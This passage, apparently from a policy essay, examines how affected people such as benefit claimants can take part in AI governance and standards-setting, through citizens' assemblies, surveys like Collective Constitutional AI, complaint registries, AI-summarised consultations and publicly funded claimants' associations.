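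A Swiss assembly two years later was larger and more carefully selected. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers by a weighted lottery, which adjusted each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. This partly corrected for who had volunteered. People with a university-level education made up 44 percent of those who answered the questionnaire and 49 percent of the volunteers, but 37.5 percent of the final group.

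The assembly met in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The proposals were not binding, and the organisers described them as a "working basis" for later debate.

Very few of the 40 members were unemployed, and most came from households with enough money. None of the 20 proposals dealt specifically with wrong decisions about individuals, although the preamble included a request for limits on AI systems' power to decide. In the earlier questionnaire, 50 percent of respondents were worried about biased or unfair decisions, the lowest share for any problem listed. A cross-section of the public will tend to care less about a harm that affects only a few people.

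A panel of 40 randomly chosen benefit claimants would have only a 55 percent chance of including anyone whom the face-matching software reads badly. A small test of the software could miss these people in the same way. An organiser can invite more people from small groups, but the panel would then be less representative. By the disability movement's test, a panel of claimants would still not be an organisation of claimants, because other claimants could not instruct its members or replace them. It would also disband before anyone knew whether the committee had followed its advice.

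A permanent panel could check this. The People's Panel asked to continue, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that Britain set up a standing assembly. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee also recommended an assembly on AI in June 2026. An earlier Irish assembly shows that assemblies can matter. In 2017 it recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a referendum the next year. The government had promised in advance to respond to each of the assembly's recommendations.

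Standards bodies could make the same promise about a narrow question. Before drafting begins, they could ask a panel how many genuine claimants an office may wrongly refuse in order to stop one fraud, and the committee would have to explain any departure from the panel's answer. Panels are less suited to questions of fact. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility, but usually lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical incident.

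For catastrophic risks, the panel might have to be global. Landemore, a political scientist, argues for this in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The essay argues that evaluators engaged by AI companies cannot reassure a rival company or government, so a slowdown needs a witness that all sides trust. It proposes a global assembly independent of companies and governments. But a standards committee needs specific recommendations, and DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, warns that global exercises often produce ones too broad to use. It cites a global climate assembly whose declaration consisted of seven one-sentence statements.

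### Surveys and online deliberation

Surveys reach more people than panels do, but each person contributes less. For the public constitution of 2023, Americans proposed and voted on chatbot principles for Anthropic through a survey combined with simple deliberation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain that they excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Those people therefore could not take part even if generative AI had harmed them.

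The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements, which the organisers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and any that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant. Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723.

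*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is slightly unfair, because strong opposition in the smaller group could keep a statement out. But the method protected only groups that the software could detect from their votes. Suppose 20 of the larger group's 708 members had facial paralysis. If all 20 had switched from supporting a statement to opposing it, the statement's score would have fallen by less than 0.03.

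Even so, the participants chose a principle that Anthropic's own list lacked, which asked for answers accessible and adaptable to disabled people. Anthropic trained two research models that differed only in their principles. The model with the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, and the improvement for disability was comparatively large. It did about as well as the other model in mathematics and language. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, so it is plausible but unproven that the disability principle contributed to the improvement. The experiment did not commit Anthropic to using the public's list in its products.

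OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design such methods, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Nearly 1,000 teams had applied. One of the ten worked with disabled Americans and people from the global South. Another used chatbots to ask people about the values behind their opinions. The teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A committee that relied on online volunteers might therefore underestimate public concern.

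OpenAI had said that the results of its Democratic Inputs programme would not be binding. Moats and Ganguly (2024) contacted the teams and heard back from six. Their paper, *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reports that OpenAI did not steer the work, but that many of the teams thought the company had little interest in the results. It also quotes Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who called exercises with nothing at stake "market research".

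OpenAI's next large exercise led to changes in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

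This went further than the 2023 trials, because the Model Spec guides real products. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the decisions. It did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not correct any misunderstandings. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and it did not create an organisation of the people consulted.

A standards committee could use a survey more modestly, by showing claimants how many wrongful refusals and frauds to expect at each of the benefits office's two thresholds and asking which they preferred and why. The answers would be useful evidence for setting a limit, provided the committee reported the views of small groups separately.

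### Unpaid work and cover

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make an unfair process look acceptable. They point out that people already do unpaid work for AI systems, such as identifying pictures to prove they are human. By the same reasoning, a claimant who spends an afternoon explaining how software refused their claim is improving a product that someone else sells. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out and offering them pay.

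Paying participants addresses the complaint about their labour, but not the complaint that consultation gives companies cover. A company can pay 1,000 people, ignore what they tell it and still advertise that it consulted them. *Power to the People?* (2022) quotes a French poster from 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate", starting with "I participate" and ending with "they profit". *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review which found that a majority of recent projects only informed or consulted participants, which gave them little power.

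Some non-binding exercises are still useful despite this criticism. The public constitution produced a principle on disability that Anthropic's staff had left out. Moats and Ganguly also did not doubt the good intentions of OpenAI's staff or the teams. To keep a consultation from serving as cover, committees can announce in advance which decision is open, who will make it and when they will respond. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "democracy levels" to describe how far an organisation has handed decisions to a democratic process. A committee that had to state its level before it began would find it harder to present a survey as shared power.

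Sloane and colleagues also propose a searchable database of projects in which participation failed. This would help organisers avoid repeating mistakes, such as inviting people after the important decisions have been made. It would also record the experience of participants who have no organisation to do so.

### Local methods and global systems

Participatory design began in individual workplaces, whereas one AI model may serve a billion people. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) examines how these two ways of working conflict. As *Participatory AI* summarises the argument, companies develop AI centrally, while participation spreads decisions among many people. Companies also tend to define the public by calculation, for example as a representative sample, whereas people in participatory projects often come forward because they share a problem. Companies value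 public input if it improves the product, but participants may think they deserve a say even if it doesn't.

In a small trial, Moats and Ganguly met teachers in Kolkata, India, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, but the teachers did not mind those. One teacher worried instead that if schools across the country used the same chatbot, pupils would learn to predict the questions. A large survey that asked only about cultural bias would have missed this concern.

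Young and colleagues argue that participation needs investment in infrastructure, as commercial AI did, and do not conclude that it has to stay small. In a separate article, *Participatory AI begin with the most affected people*, Young calls the tensions "not irresoluble". Another answer is to concentrate on particular uses, such as lending or teaching, instead of the general model behind them. Moats and Ganguly find this approach in *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024).

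This approach suits standards better than it suits models, because a committee can turn a local discovery into a requirement that applies elsewhere. After hearing the teachers, it could require suppliers of quiz software to measure how often the software repeats itself, so that other schools would not need to hold the same discussion. This works less well when local groups want different things. The committee would then have to choose between them, or let each school or benefits office set its own limit with the people it serves.

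*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of such projects, questions whether methods used for one part of a system, such as a performance measure, also work for decisions about a large model's data and purpose. If they don't, affected people could fairly easily help set a limit on errors but would find it much harder to influence how a company trains its general-purpose models.

### Complaints and incident records

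Complaints can inform a committee about people's experience even if those people never meet. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, collects reports of suspected side effects of medicines. Patients can report directly, and the regulator looks for patterns that no single patient or doctor could see.

A similar record for the benefits office could reveal that its software treats one group badly. If one in ten of the 300 wrongly refused claimants complained, the office would receive about 30 complaints. Six would come from the 200 people whose faces the software reads badly. This group makes up 2 percent of claimants but would account for 20 percent of complaints, which should be enough to prompt a proper test. But the pattern would appear only if the form let people say what they thought had gone wrong.

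The EU's AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national authority, but these complaints do not automatically reach standards committees. The authority could send committees an anonymised summary every year. A committee could then turn common complaints into test cases, or reopen a clause when complaints about it passed an agreed number. The flight recorder that the People's Panel wanted would add technical evidence, because people may describe what happened to them without explaining why.

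People who don't know that anyone used AI on them, such as rejected job applicants and overcharged shoppers, would rarely appear in the records. Records also provide no one to bargain with, so if a supplier proposes a cheaper remedy, nobody on the list of complaints can accept or refuse it.

The disability movement's distinction applies to whoever runs the registry. A company that manages its own registry, as under the Canadian AI standard, chooses the categories and decides when it has resolved a complaint. An independent registry with claimants on its board would be more credible, but it would still need people to represent it on committees.

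### Using AI to summarise the responses

A committee can't easily read every response to a large consultation. At five minutes each, 10,000 responses would take about 830 hours to read, so the committee may want to use AI summaries. These may be better than leaving most of the responses unread.

A summary may leave out unusual people. *Could using AI to filter Government consultation responses lead to “algorithmic silencing” of neurodivergent voices?* (Tirraoro, 2026) raises this concern about consultations on special educational needs policy. The people most affected by the policy may write in ways that software handles badly, and may raise points that few others do.

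The OpenAI trials give this concern some support. In the 2025 exercise, a researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect expression of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition software worked poorly with Tagalog and other local languages. When the teachers in Kolkata laughed at one of ChatGPT's questions, even the researchers in the room could not tell whether the teachers were charmed or mocking it. Moats and Ganguly doubted that an AI summary would catch such ambivalence.

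Checking a random sample by hand can miss a small group's concerns. If 50 of the 10,000 responses mention the software's trouble with facial burns, a sample of 200 has only a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. The committee should also read every response from people who say they belong to a small group, and let respondents correct the summary before the committee uses it. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that the public still trusted a process that used AI if it included human steps, such as expert editing or a final vote.

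### Public money for new organisations

Governments could instead help affected people to organise, as American federal grants helped the disability movement. Suppose, for illustration, that a benefits agency sends out a million decisions a year and encloses with each an invitation to join a claimants' association. If one person in 1,000 joins, the association has 1,000 members. A grant of €200,000 for staff and meetings would cost 20 cents per decision. Claimants would be unlikely to pay even this themselves, for the reasons Olson gives, but a government can add it to the agency's running costs. The agency could send the invitations without giving anyone's name to the association.

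The Netherlands offers a partial precedent. A 2002 law there provided for a national council in which representatives of benefit claimants consult with the agencies that pay the benefits. Unemployed people can therefore have lasting representation when the state supports it.

A publicly funded association would be an organisation of claimants only if claimants controlled it, including its choice of representatives on standards committees. Officials might choose to fund a group that never opposed them, or cut the grant of one that did. Both would be harder if the money came through an independent foundation and was committed for several years at a time.

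This would work best for people with a continuing interest, such as claimants, patients and platform workers. Rejected applicants might join while they were looking for work and leave when they found it, so their association would need permanent staff. Shoppers overcharged by $20 would still have little reason to attend a meeting, and would have to rely on consumer bodies.

New organisations also take time to become useful. Disabled in Action took about two years to grow large, even though its founders already knew one another. A claimants' association that began in 2027 would probably be too late for the first edition of JTC 21's standards, but it could be ready for the first revision if someone paid for it to start now.
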